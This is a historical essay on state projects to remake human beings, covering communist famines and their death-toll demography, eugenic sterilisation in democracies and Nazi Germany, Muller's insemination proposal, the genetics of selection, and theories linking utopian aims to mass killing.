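The Chinese communists inherited the Soviet ideal, but they were also continuing a Chinese debate about national character. Cheng (2008), a history of the New Man from the Enlightenment to the Soviet Union, China and Cuba, finds that Chinese nationalists were debating a new national character at the turn of the twentieth century. In 1958 Mao Zedong wrote that the Chinese people were "poor and blank", and he considered this an advantage because one can write beautiful characters on a blank sheet of paper.

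In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, meant to industrialise China and take it most of the way to communism within a few years. Officials merged farms into communes of several thousand households, banned private farming and replaced family meals with canteens. They sent farm workers to build dams and smelt iron in backyard furnaces. They punished resistance with forced labour and struggle sessions, in which a crowd shouted at the victim and often beat him.

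During China's Great Leap Forward, officials competed to report impossibly large harvests. According to an EBSCO reference article, the government announced 375 million tons of grain in one year when farmers had produced about 200 million. The state based its share on the reported harvest, so it could take nearly all the grain farmers had actually grown. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy and Mao dismissed him. After that, a county official needed courage to report that people were starving. In Anhui province the official death rate rose from 0.91 per cent in 1957 to 6.86 per cent in 1960, according to figures in *Aftershock*, a study of company heads who lived through the famine. The World Peace Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* gives a death toll of 10.3 million for Sichuan alone, more than for any other famine on its list for the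 past 150 years.

Nobody counted the victims as they died, so demographers estimate excess deaths, the deaths above the number expected had earlier death rates continued. The simplest method takes three figures:

excess deaths = (actual death rate − expected death rate) × population

China's official death rate rose from 10.8 per thousand in 1957, the last year before the Great Leap Forward, to 25.4 per thousand in 1960. In a population of about 660 million, that increase of 14.6 per thousand means about 9.6 million excess deaths in 1960 alone. The same calculation for the other years, keeping the population at 660 million for simplicity, gives these results.

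| Year | Official deaths per thousand | Above the 1957 rate | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 12.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 million |
| 1959 | 14.6 | 3.8 | 2.5 million |
| 1960 | 25.4 | 14.6 | 9.6 million |
| 1961 | 14.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 million |

The total is about 15 million excess deaths, which most demographers think is much too low. In *China's Changing Population* (1987), Judith Banister got a similar figure from the official data, then doubled it to 30 million because registrars had missed many deaths. If they missed one death in three every year, the true death rates would be 16.2 per thousand in 1957 and 38.1 in 1960, and the excess for 1960 would rise from 9.6 million to about 14.5 million. If they missed deaths only in 1957, correcting the mistake would raise the expected death rate and lower the toll. The correction depends on when registrars missed deaths, and starving villages probably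 kept worse records than well-fed ones.

Ukraine shows how large the correction can be. Worldcrunch gives death rates there of 18 per thousand in a normal year, 22 in 1932 and 60 in 1933. In a population of some 30 million, those rates imply about 1.4 million excess deaths. Levchuk and colleagues estimate 3.94 million because they reconstructed the population year by year between two censuses and added the deaths that registrars had missed.

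The expected death rate is also a matter of judgement. *Nutrition deficiency increases the risk of stomach cancer mortality*, a study of one county in Shandong province, uses the average for 1956–58 instead of a single year. For Shandong as a whole this hardly matters, since the rate was steady at about 12 per thousand before it reached 23.6 in 1960. It matters more for a country whose death rate was falling fast, because a demographer who assumes the fall would have continued will expect fewer deaths in 1960 and find a larger excess. The historian Frank Dikötter arrived at 45 million excess deaths partly by trusting local archives over the official series. The economist Cormac Ó Gráda objected that Dikötter's normal death rate, 10 per thousand, was implausibly low for such a poor country.

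Some large totals include births that never happened as well as deaths. For Ukraine, *Demography of a man-made human catastrophe* (Rudnytskyi, Levchuk and colleagues, 2015) estimates 3.9 million excess deaths and, separately, 0.6 million lost births. In China, there may have been as many lost and postponed births as deaths, so counting both could roughly double the toll. Most scholarly estimates of the deaths alone fall between 15 and 45 million, and demographers' estimates based on later censuses cluster around 30 million. Few demographers accept the lowest published figure, about 3.5 million, which comes from a Chinese mathematician who attributes most of the missing people to errors in household registration.

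Mao tried to change people's minds more directly in the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966. The party announced a revolution that "touches people to their very souls". Students calling themselves Red Guards attacked teachers, officials and anyone with a bad class label. The government stopped university entrance examinations for about a decade and sent some 17 million young people from the cities to learn from peasants. The sociologist Andrew Walder estimates that 1.1 to 1.6 million people died, most of them killed by soldiers, militias and officials rather than students.

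### Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's communist party, captured Phnom Penh in April 1975 and within days marched its inhabitants into the countryside. The city then held around two million people, many of them refugees from the civil war. The Khmer Rouge abolished money, markets and private property, closed most schools and suppressed Buddhism. They divided the population into "base people", mostly peasants from areas they already held, and "new people", the evacuees. The new people received the smallest rations and the least protection. They were supposed to lose their city habits by growing rice. The plan called for three tonnes per hectare, though Cambodian fields had usually produced about one.

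The regime killed officers and officials of the old government, then people it suspected within its own ranks, and often their relatives. It also singled out the Vietnamese and the Cham, a Muslim minority. Part of the reason was hatred of Vietnam, which no theory of the New Man required.

Cambodia had no usable death registers for these years, so demographers work backwards. Apart from migration, a population can grow only by births and shrink only by deaths, and therefore:

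deaths = people at the start + births + arrivals − departures − people at the end

Excess deaths are total deaths minus those that would have happened anyway. In an example with invented numbers, a country starts with 8 million people, has 1 million births, loses 200,000 emigrants and ends with 6.6 million people, so 2.2 million people have died. If 600,000 of those deaths were expected, 1.6 million were excess. An error of 300,000 in the final headcount would change the result by the same amount, and Cambodia held no full census between 1962 and 1998.

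Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, dealt with this by repeatedly running a more detailed version of the calculation, by age and sex, and varying the inputs across their plausible ranges. His median estimate is 1.9 million excess deaths, or 21 per cent of the population, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.2 to 2.8 million. Nearly half of the earlier estimates, which ranged from 741,000 to 3.3 million, fall outside that interval. The government that replaced the Khmer Rouge produced the highest figure by collecting reports of deaths across the country, without checking whether several relatives had reported the same person.

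Other researchers' estimates are similar. Kiernan, in *The Demography of Genocide in Southeast Asia*, concludes that more than a fifth of the population died. Cambodia Tribunal Monitor's *KRT Releases Demographic Survey Results* (2010) reports that demographers working for the Khmer Rouge tribunal estimated 1.75 to 2.2 million deaths in a population of about 8 million, or 22 to 28 per cent. They estimated that 800,000 to 1.3 million of these deaths were violent and that hunger, overwork and other causes killed the rest. The number of violent deaths is much less certain than the total, since earlier estimates range from about 100,000 to 1.1 million.

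The death toll under the Khmer Rouge, who ruled for less than four years, was far higher as a share of population than that of the Soviet or Chinese famine. The Soviet famine killed roughly 5 per cent of the country's people by Levchuk's figures, and the Chinese famine killed a similar share if 30 million died.

### Did the New Man appear?

By the 1960s the person that Soviet life had actually produced had a name, *Homo Sovieticus*. Joseph Novak used it as a book title in 1962, and the novelist Alexander Zinoviev made it famous twenty years later. According to Soboleva, later authors describe this figure as depending on the authorities, avoiding initiative and responsibility, conforming out of fear, and not caring about common property or the results of his work. Indifference to common property is nearly the opposite of what the party had wanted.

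The term *Homo Sovieticus* began as satire, and anyone looking for passive, evasive people can find them in any country. Soboleva complains that scholars have hardly studied the better side of Soviet character. But Zinoviev's explanation of the type as a product of adaptation is plausible, because people who could lose their jobs or their freedom for taking the wrong initiative had good reason to take none. This fits Engels's view that conditions shape people, although the conditions were not the ones the party thought it had created.

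Germany offers a better test, because one nation lived under two systems for about forty years and then reunited. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private individuals should provide for people who were sick, old or unemployed. East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide, even among people with similar incomes and prospects. The difference was largest among older people, who had spent longer under communism. It was shrinking, and the economists calculated that it would vanish within one or two generations.

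Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) have since pointed out that the regions that became East Germany already had more industrial workers and fewer churchgoers before the war, and that about a fifth of the population fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Those who left were probably keener on markets than those who stayed. This weakens the case that communism caused the whole difference between East and West Germans, but it does not easily explain why the attitudes are strongest in the people who lived under communism longest.

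So communism probably did change what East Germans believed. But believing that the state should pay for pensions is a much smaller change than becoming Trotsky's superman, and many Swedes believe the same without having lived under communism. East Germans also began to change back once conditions changed again, as the Bolshevik theory would predict.

*Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina and four co-authors, 2020) followed the families of Chinese landlords and rich peasants whose land the communists had confiscated. The levelling worked for one generation, as the children, who grew up with bad class labels and restricted schooling, did no better than their neighbours. But the grandchildren earn about 16 per cent more than people from other families and have over 11 per cent more years of schooling. They are also more individualistic, less bothered by inequality and more inclined to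 think that hard work leads to success. Their parents and grandparents had no land to leave them, and the study suggests that they passed on attitudes, skills and family connections instead.

This is strong evidence that confiscation and persecution did not eliminate differences between families. It is weaker evidence about China as a whole, since everyone's character might have changed while the old elite kept its advantage. But the revolution was supposed to end this kind of inheritance, and the state had used nearly every means it had.

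### Literacy, health and industry

Communist governments did make changes that most people welcomed. Among Soviet citizens aged 9 to 49, literacy rose from about 57 per cent in 1926 to 87 per cent in 1939. In China, life expectancy rose from around 40 years or less in 1949 to the mid-sixties by the end of the 1970s, despite the famine. Much of that increase came from mass vaccination, cleaner water and village health workers.

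These gains saved an enormous number of lives. In *Hunger and Public Action*, Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen (1989) compared China with India. India was democratic and had no famine on this scale after independence, but its death rate in ordinary years was higher than China's. They calculated that this difference killed more people in India every eight years or so than the famine had killed in China. Counting only the famine therefore gives a misleading picture of how the Chinese government affected its people's chances of survival.

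The comparison does not show that the gains required force. A state can build clinics without seizing a village's seed grain, and the Great Leap interrupted the fall in China's death rate. The Indian state of Kerala reached about 90 per cent literacy and a life expectancy of around 70 by the early 1990s, although its income per head was no higher than the Indian average. Communists governed Kerala for part of that time, but they had to win elections and left office when they lost. Kerala had a head start, because its princes and missionaries had been building schools since the nineteenth century, but it still shows that a poor society can teach almost everyone to read without labour camps.

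A defender of force has a better case on Soviet industry. Steel production rose from about 4 million tonnes in 1928 to 18 million in 1940. Stalin said in 1931 that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind its rivals and had ten years to catch up or be crushed, and Germany invaded ten years later. If collectivisation had funded the tanks that stopped Hitler, one could argue that it saved more people than it killed.

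Economists who have tried to measure its contribution doubt this. In *Farm to Factory*, Robert Allen (2003) credits heavy state investment with most of the growth, and his simulations suggest that the Soviet Union could have industrialised almost as fast if peasants had kept their farms and sold their grain on the market. Collectivisation brought workers to the cities, but it also led to the loss of about half the country's livestock, including many plough horses, which factories then had to replace with tractors. The case for the Great Leap Forward is even weaker. The economist Dwight Perkins has argued that its huge investments gained China very little. Allen's simulations don't settle whether a government that depended on peasants' willingness to sell could have kept up such investment through a bad harvest. But his account of Soviet growth only requires peasants to trade, and doesn't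 depend on anyone remoulding them.

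## What happened when states tried to breed better human beings?

Unlike the Bolsheviks, eugenicists thought that heredity largely determined a person's intelligence, health and conduct. They therefore expected to improve the next generation far more by influencing who had children than by improving schools or wages. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Amy and Rowlands, in *Legalised non-consensual sterilisation*, distinguish positive eugenics, which encourages the people thought most capable to have children, from negative eugenics, which aims to reduce the number of children born to people thought unfit. Governments encouraged births with loans, medals and maternity homes, and tried to prevent them with marriage bans, confinement in institutions and, above all, sterilisation.

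Positive eugenics need not involve force, since a couple can turn down a loan. Negative eugenics can also be voluntary, as when couples today ask for genetic screening to avoid some births, but early twentieth-century governments mostly relied on compulsion.

### Sterilisation in democracies

Indiana passed the first eugenic sterilisation law in 1907, and California followed in 1909. By Amy and Rowlands's count, 31 American states sterilised over 65,000 people before the practice ended, while Eugenic Rubicon's *Living Survivors and the Case for Reparations* gives 60,000 in 32 states. California alone accounted for about 20,000.

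Courts struck down many of the early sterilization laws, so Virginia wrote its 1924 act with elaborate safeguards. The superintendent of an institution had to petition a board, notify the inmate and let her attend the hearing. The inmate could then appeal through the state courts. The test case concerned Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old in the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded. Officials had classed Buck, her mother and her baby daughter as feeble-minded.

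In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Virginia's compulsory sterilisation law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that a country that may ask its best citizens to die for it may ask a smaller sacrifice of those who "sap the strength of the State". He thought the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes, and added that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". He also argued that sterilised inmates could go home, freeing their places for others.

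The vaccination precedent was weaker than Holmes made it sound, because the man in that case had faced only a five-dollar fine for refusing. Holmes also took the facts about Buck from the lower courts. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later showed that her lawyer had been a director of the Colony and called no witnesses for her. Buck said her daughter was conceived when a relative of her foster parents raped her. The girl made the honour roll at school before dying at eight.

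Virginia had followed its procedure exactly, but the procedure did not protect Buck because everyone running it believed the same theory. The eugenics board in Alberta, Canada, had the same defect. Amy and Rowlands report that it considered 4,800 cases between 1928 and 1972, spent an average of 13 minutes on each, approved 4,725 and refused none.

American sterilisations fell during the Second World War, but North Carolina expanded its programme afterwards and let welfare officials nominate their own clients. It sterilised about 7,600 people between 1929 and 1974, some of them nine-year-old girls. By then many officials cared more about the cost of welfare than about heredity. In 1973 a clinic in Alabama sterilised two sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had signed the form with an X and believed she was agreeing to contraceptive injections.

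Britain, where eugenics began, never passed a sterilisation law. Amy and Rowlands attribute this mainly to the Labour Party, which thought the proposals were aimed at the working class. Canada's Catholic provinces passed no such laws either. Elections protected people from eugenics only where a powerful party or church was willing to defend them.

Sweden had no such opposition, and its parliament passed sterilisation laws in 1934 and 1941 with broad cross-party agreement. Doctors carried out 63,000 sterilisations between 1935 and 1975. According to Läkartidningen's *Regering och riksdag var anmärkningsvärt passiva* (2000), a report on the official inquiry, most operations were coerced for the first twenty years and voluntary from the mid-1950s. The total therefore overstates the number of victims, but even half of it would be a much larger share of the population than was sterilised in the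 United States.

The 1941 law required consent in principle, except from people judged unable to give it. The Swedish Government's *Redogörelse för steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige åren 1935–1975* (2001), a report to parliament, lists the circumstances in which a signature did not count as real consent. Some women had signed because an authority made sterilisation a condition for an abortion or maternity aid. Others had needed permission to marry or had been living in an institution. Officials could get these signatures without physical force because they controlled something the signers badly needed.

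The Swedish government appointed the inquiry in 1997, after articles by the journalist Maciej Zaremba caused a national scandal. Until then, the government had made payments in only 17 cases, where officials had broken the rules of the time. A law of 1999 offered every victim the same 175,000 kronor. The inquiry had advised against assessing each person's suffering, because the result would depend on how well an elderly applicant could describe events from fifty years before. The government expected to pay between 500 and 1,000 people, but just under 2,000 received the money, according to Forum för levande historia, a public agency.

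American states acted later, when fewer victims were alive. North Carolina paid 220 people $20,000 each in 2014. *California's Sterilization Survivors* (2017) estimated that at most 831 people sterilised in the state's institutions were still alive in 2016, with an average age of nearly 88. In 2021, California agreed to compensate its survivors. The Los Angeles Times' *California poised to pay compensation to victims of forced sterilization* (2021) reported that only a few hundred of those sterilised under the eugenics law were still alive by then.

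### Germany

German eugenicists, who called their field racial hygiene, studied the American laws closely. *Kallmann Syndrome*, an article on the psychiatrist Franz Kallmann, traces a German sterilisation plan of 1932 partly to *Eugenical Sterilization in the United States*, by the American eugenicist Harry Laughlin. The plan required consent. Hitler came to power the following January, and his government's law of 14 July 1933 dropped that requirement.

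The law covered nine conditions, including schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary blindness and deafness, "feeble-mindedness" and severe alcoholism. Doctors had to report patients who had them. A hereditary health court of one judge and two doctors then decided each case in private. The police could bring in anyone who failed to turn up for the operation. Doctors sterilised about 400,000 people by 1945. The historian Gisela Bock has estimated that about 5,000 people, most of them women, died from the operation.

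The government soon applied the same approach to race. In the autumn of 1935 it banned marriages between Jews and other Germans, and a month later marriages involving people with hereditary illnesses. In 1937 the Gestapo secretly arranged the sterilisation of several hundred children whose fathers were colonial soldiers in the French army of occupation. These children had no listed illness, so the operations were illegal even under the 1933 law.

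The killing of disabled people began with children in 1939. Hitler then authorised doctors to kill adult patients, in a letter dated 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland. The programme became known as T4, after the address of its Berlin office. Asylums filled in a form for each patient, covering diagnosis and ability to work. Psychiatrists in the programme decided from the form alone who would die. Buses took those patients to one of six institutions, where staff gassed them with carbon monoxide in rooms disguised as showers. *Psychiatry during the Nazi era* describes psychiatrists taking part at every stage, from planning to directing patients on arrival.

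By August 1941 the gassings had killed over 70,000 people, according to the National WWII Museum. Hitler then halted them, after families worked out what was happening and a Catholic bishop, Clemens von Galen, denounced the killing from the pulpit. Doctors and nurses continued the killing more quietly, using drugs and starvation. *Was the killing and forced sterilization of psychiatric patients in nazi Germany a genocide?* (Thys, 2026) gives a total of 300,000 deaths, though some other estimates are nearer 200,000.

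Selective breeding does not easily explain these killings. Sterilised patients could not have children, and asylums kept men and women apart. The question about work suggests that the organisers wanted to save money and free beds for wartime use. In 1920 the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche had already called for killing patients whose lives they considered not worth living, and had emphasised the cost of their care. A generation of doctors had learned from eugenics to think of such patients as a burden on the nation, which made the proposal easier to accept.

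The Nazi government also tried to increase births among people it approved of. It lent money to newly married couples who passed a medical and racial check, and cancelled a quarter of the debt for each child. In December 1935 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, founded Lebensborn, an organisation that ran maternity homes. Most of the women who came to them were unmarried and already pregnant, and Lebensborn let them give birth in secret if they and the father met its racial standards. The homes were not the stud farms described in popular accounts. About 7,000 to 8,000 children were born in the German homes in about ten years, when Germany had over a million births a year. During the war, the SS also kidnapped children who looked Nordic from Poland and elsewhere, and Lebensborn placed some of them with German families.

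The conquest of eastern Europe allowed Himmler to plan on a far larger scale. In 1941 and 1942 his staff drew up versions of a General Plan for the East, under which German farmers would settle Poland, the Baltic countries and much of the western Soviet Union over about thirty years. One version involved removing some 31 million inhabitants. Racial examiners were to pick out those fit to become Germans, and the rest would go to Siberia, do forced labour or die. Other officials planned to feed the army from Soviet farmland and expected this to starve tens of millions. Germany lost the war before it could carry out most of these plans, but it drove more than 100,000 Poles from the Zamość region to make way for settlers, and around three million Soviet prisoners of war died in German captivity, many of them from hunger.

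Germany began murdering Jews on a mass scale during the same invasion. From June 1941, German units and local helpers shot Jewish men, and within weeks they were shooting women and children too. By the end of the war, Germany and its collaborators had killed about six million Jews. They also killed at least 200,000 Roma, whom German race scientists had spent years registering and measuring. Nazi leaders saw both peoples as hereditary threats to a Germany they meant to make racially pure.

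T4 staff supplied much of the expertise. About a hundred of them went to Poland to build and run the camps of Bełżec, Sobibór and Treblinka, where they helped to kill around 1.7 million Jews. The first commandant of Treblinka, Irmfried Eberl, was a doctor who had run two of the asylum gas chambers. The camps used false showers, as the asylums had, but with engine exhaust instead of bottled gas. Another T4 doctor, Horst Schumann, directed gassings at two asylums before going to Auschwitz, where he tested X-rays on prisoners as a cheap way to sterilise whole populations.

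This overlap is very strong evidence that one programme made the next easier to carry out, but weaker evidence about motive. The mass shootings began without T4's help, and the Nazis feared Jews as a powerful enemy, while nobody saw asylum patients that way. Antisemitism was also many centuries older than eugenics.

### Muller's letter to Stalin

Soviet eugenicists were milder than German or American ones. Bardziński (2013), in *The Concept of the 'New Soviet Man' As a Eugenic Project*, notes that they largely rejected sterilisation and preferred better living conditions, re-education and preventive medicine. Their boldest proposal for positive eugenics came in 1929, when the geneticist Aleksandr Serebrovsky suggested artificial insemination from outstanding men, each of whom might father a thousand children or more. A popular poet mocked him in verse, and the party closed down the movement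 soon afterwards.

Hermann Muller, an American geneticist and socialist, revived the idea. He was famous for discovering that X-rays cause mutations, and in 1933 he moved from Berlin to a genetics institute in Leningrad. He despised the American movement because he thought nobody could compare the heredity of rich and poor until both had the same chances in life. *With and Without Galton* quotes him as saying in May 1936, "True eugenics can only be a product of socialism."

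In the same month he wrote to Stalin and enclosed his book *Out of the Night*. He proposed a mass program in which willing women would conceive with sperm from exceptionally gifted men. He argued that no natural law makes people love only their biological children. He expected noteworthy results within twenty years, which would help the Soviet Union in its contest with capitalism. Within a few generations, he thought, almost everybody could have the gifts of those then called geniuses.

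Muller's scheme, as proposed, involved no killing or compulsion, so it was a peaceful way of producing more capable people. But he was asking Stalin to run it. Soviet officials had also described joining a collective farm as voluntary, then forced peasants to join in order to fill quotas. A local health department with a target for inseminations might well have coerced women in the same way.

Stalin never put Muller's ideas into practice. According to Indiana University Libraries' *Leaving the USSR*, Muller heard in early 1937 that Stalin had read his book, rejected its vision and was preparing an attack on it. The plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov urged him to leave. Muller did not want his departure to harm his colleagues, so he left to work on blood transfusion for the Republican side in the Spanish Civil War.

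Those who stayed were in danger. The secret police shot Solomon Levit, who had directed an institute of medical genetics, in 1938. They arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. By then Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin favoured, dominated Soviet biology. Lysenko taught that plants and animals pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives, which suited the Marxist belief that conditions make people what they are. In 1948, with Stalin's backing, he had genetics outlawed, and it did not fully recover until the mid-1960s.

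Bardziński argues that Soviet policy under Lysenko was a vast eugenic programme, since better conditions were supposed to produce better heredity. This stretches the word "eugenic" too far, because nobody was trying to influence who had children. Stalin's government wanted more births and banned abortion in June 1936, but it did not care much who the parents were.

### Could it have worked?

Eugenicists promised to reduce hereditary illness and disability. For the simplest kind of trait, one can calculate how fast sterilisation would have done so.

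A recessive condition appears only in people who inherit the same gene variant from both parents. Call the frequency of that variant q and the frequency of the normal version p, so that p + q = 1. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a fraction p² of them have no copy of the variant, 2pq are healthy carriers with one copy, and q² have two copies and are affected. Now suppose that no affected person ever has children. The parents of the next generation all come from the first two groups, which make up p² + 2pq of the population. Half of the carriers' copies are the variant, so its frequency in the next generation is

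q₁ = pq / (p² + 2pq) = q / (p + 2q) = q / (1 + q)

Taking reciprocals gives 1/q₁ = 1/q + 1. Each further generation adds another 1, so after n generations 1/qₙ = 1/q₀ + n, or

qₙ = q₀ / (1 + nq₀)

The frequency halves after 1/q₀ generations. For a variant with a starting frequency of 0.01, which affects one person in 10,000, that is 100 generations, or at least 2,500 years.

| Generations | Frequency of the variant | Affected people per million | Healthy carriers |
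|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 100 | 1.98% |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 98 | 1.96% |
| 10 | 0.0091 | 83 | 1.80% |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 25 | 1.00% |

Progress is slow because there are initially 198 healthy carriers for every affected person, and the state leaves all of them alone. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula ignores new mutations, which keep replacing the variants that selection removes.

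Geneticists knew this before most of the sterilisations took place. In 1917 the British geneticist Reginald Punnett calculated that if feeble-mindedness were a recessive trait found in one person in a hundred, it would take more than 8,000 years of selection to bring it below one in 100,000. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a committed eugenicist, replied in 1924 that the first generation mattered more than the last. Selection works faster on common variants, and with q₀ = 0.1 the formula gives 17 per cent fewer affected people after one generation. Fisher's arithmetic was right, but his argument depended on feeble-mindedness being a simple inherited trait, and officials also gave that label to poor, unschooled or unmarried girls such as Carrie Buck.

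A dominant condition, caused by a single copy of a gene variant, would disappear much faster because it has no healthy carriers. If a state could identify and sterilise everyone affected before they had children, only cases caused by new mutations would remain after one generation. The German law's clearest example was Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, but its symptoms usually begin after people have started families. A state could have stopped it only by sterilising every child of a patient, half of whom do not carry the variant.

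The largest programmes concentrated on mental illness, although research had already failed to show that it followed a simple pattern of inheritance. Ernst Rüdin, the leading German psychiatric geneticist, had looked for a recessive pattern in schizophrenia. The history *‘Almost nothing is firmly established’* records that he found the diagnosis in 5 per cent of the children he studied, while a simple recessive trait would have produced 25 per cent. His next large study, on manic-depressive illness, did not fit a simple pattern either, and *Ernst Rüdin's Unpublished 1922-1925 Study* (Kösters, Steinberg and colleagues, 2015) found that he never published it. Rüdin later helped to write the official commentary on the 1933 law.

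Torrey and Yolken estimate in *Psychiatric genocide* that doctors in the German programme sterilised or killed between 220,000 and 269,500 people with schizophrenia, or 73 to 100 per cent of all those living in Germany between 1939 and 1945. Surveys after the war found few people with the illness, as one would expect when so many patients were dead. But the rate of new cases was unexpectedly high. In Mannheim, doctors diagnosed an average of 59 new cases a year per 100,000 people between 1974 and 1980, against an average of 24 in eleven studies from other countries. Torrey and Yolken conclude that the programme had no apparent long-term effect on the rate of new cases. Levine repeats some of their figures in *What Happened After a Nation Methodically Murdered Its Schizophrenics?*

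Schizophrenia could still be hereditary, although some critics of psychiatry take this as proof that it is not. Geneticists now think that many genes each add slightly to a person's risk, along with other causes, and that people become ill when their total risk passes a threshold. Suppose that 1 per cent of people have the illness and that 80 per cent of the variation in risk is inherited, a common estimate from twin studies. If no patients had children, the rate in the next generation would fall from 100 people in every 10,000 to about 94. To have a good chance of detecting such a small change, researchers would need to examine nearly half a million people before the programme and as many after it. Differences in diagnosis, migration and city life could easily hide the change, and could also account for Mannheim's high figure.

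So Torrey and Yolken's result is roughly what one would expect if schizophrenia is strongly inherited through many genes. It does not help defend the programme, because a defender would have to justify all those operations and killings by a benefit too small to detect. The true benefit was probably even smaller, since people with schizophrenia already had far fewer children than average.

Muller's method would have worked much faster, at least in theory. Animal breeders use a simple rule:

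change in the next generation = heritability × average advantage of the parents

A programme that chooses a few fathers can move the average much further than one that excludes a small minority of parents, and it does not need to sterilise anyone. Suppose inherited differences account for half the variation in some ability (a heritability of one half), the chosen fathers score three standard deviations above average, and the mothers are average. The parents' average advantage is then 1.5 standard deviations, and their children would on average score 0.75 standard deviations above the population, or about 11 points on an IQ scale. Sterilising every patient with schizophrenia would shift the average risk by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

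But somebody has to choose the fathers. In *Out of the Night*, Muller had named Lenin and Marx among the men whose qualities women would want for their children. He still promoted voluntary insemination after he returned to the United States, but by then he had replaced Lenin and Marx on his list with Einstein and Lincoln.

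## Did the aim of remaking people cause the killing?

Since the 1940s some philosophers and historians have argued that the wish for a New Man led to the killing under Stalin, Mao, Pol Pot and Hitler. Others blame dictatorship, war or fear. If the aim of remaking people is itself dangerous, it will also be dangerous when scientists and companies pursue it.

### The argument from utopia

Karl Popper, an Austrian philosopher who had left before Hitler annexed the country, distinguished two kinds of reformer in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A piecemeal engineer picks an urgent evil, such as unemployment, tries a remedy and corrects it if it fails. A utopian engineer starts from a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuilds everything to match. Popper argued against the utopian approach.

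1. Rebuilding a whole society at once requires strong central rule by a few people.
2. The rebuilding harms many people, and they complain.
3. The rulers would never finish if they gave way to every complaint, so they suppress complaints, including the reasonable ones.
4. They therefore stop finding out what their plan is doing to people.
5. Nobody can prove which ideal society is best, so the rulers end up settling disputes with rival utopians by force.

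In *The Poverty of Historicism* he added that planners who find that people dislike the new society can conclude that those people are not yet fit for it and need remoulding. Once planners reason like this, no amount of misery can show that the plan was bad.

Steps 2 to 4 describe the Great Leap Forward very well, since Mao dismissed the minister who criticised it and local officials then hid the famine. The first step is less well supported. The British government took over nearly all the country's hospitals on a single day in 1948, and it lost office three years later. Popper could reply that creating a health service is still piecemeal reform, but then it is hard to say how large a reform must be before his argument applies.

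Isaiah Berlin, who saw the Russian Revolution as a child, examined how utopians justify killing to themselves. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) he blamed the slaughter of individuals "on the altars of the great historical ideals" mainly on the belief that all good things must finally fit together. Someone who believes that permanent harmony is possible will accept almost any sacrifice to reach it. Suppose a leader thinks that killing a million people would give a one per cent chance of rescuing ten billion future people from misery. The expected gain is a hundred million people rescued, so by this reasoning he could kill a hundred times as many before the deaths outnumbered the expected rescues. Berlin answered that liberty, equality and other real goods conflict, so utopians cause certain deaths for a final harmony that can never arrive.

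Berlin's argument needs a further premise, that lives may be sacrificed to achieve the good outcome. A religious pacifist can believe in a coming paradise and still refuse to kill anyone for it. The danger comes from combining a boundless hope with a willingness to sacrifice lives for it.

In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman compared the modern state to a gardener who treats any plant that does not fit his design as a weed. Bauman thought that Hitler's and Stalin's victims died because they did not fit the design, regardless of what they had done, and that bureaucracy made the killing easier by dividing the work among people who never met the victims. The psychiatrists who condemned asylum patients on the basis of a form fit this description closely. But Swedish officials also had a design and a bureaucracy, and they sterilised people without killing them.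 In Rwanda in 1994, many of the killers used machetes on their own neighbours, so bureaucratic distance was not essential to mass killing.

Jonathan Glover begins *Humanity* (1999), his moral history of the twentieth century, with Nietzsche's challenge to morality. He asks what keeps people from cruelty if no moral law exists outside human beings, and answers that they feel sympathy and respect for one another and see themselves as people who would not do such things. Stalin's and Mao's followers learned to treat these feelings as weaknesses. But Glover finds that the same restraints also failed among the planners of bombing raids and the American soldiers who massacred villagers at My Lai, none of whom were trying to create a new humanity. On his account, belief in a great project is one of several things that can make decent people kill.

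The political scientist Benjamin Valentino came closest to explaining how the aim of remaking people leads to killing. His doctoral thesis, *Final solutions* (2001), treats mass killing as a strategy that a small group of leaders chooses to reach its most important goals or remove its worst threats, often without much public support. The book that followed applies this to communism. A government that wants to change millions of lives quickly must take away land, property and customs that people depend on. People resist, and leaders who think gentler methods are too slow or will fail turn to killing.

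Valentino's *Final Solutions* sets the threshold for mass killing at 50,000 intentional deaths within five years, and by his account most communist governments never reached it. His argument can explain why, because some of them went more slowly or gave up. Poland's rulers let peasants leave the collective farms in 1956, and most of the farms dissolved. The country stayed communist for another three decades with most of its land in private hands. Valentino's argument works less well for the Holocaust. Elderly Jewish women in Polish villages did not stand in the way of any practical goal, so we still need to explain why Nazi leaders thought their deaths were necessary.

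### Dictatorship, war and fear

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott studied large schemes for improving human life and found four conditions behind the worst disasters. The state had made society "legible", with registers and maps that let it count and find people. Its leaders held what Scott calls a high-modernist faith that experts could redesign life on scientific lines. The government was authoritarian and willing to use force. And civil society, such as churches, unions and newspapers, was too weak to resist, often because a war or revolution had just broken it.

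On this view, the wish to redesign people is one of four ingredients, and a country with elections and a free press can survive it. Sweden is an example, since it had excellent registers and confident experts but no dictator. Cambodia fits less well, because the Khmer Rouge had few trained officials and little interest in statistics, although they could watch people easily after forcing them into cooperatives.

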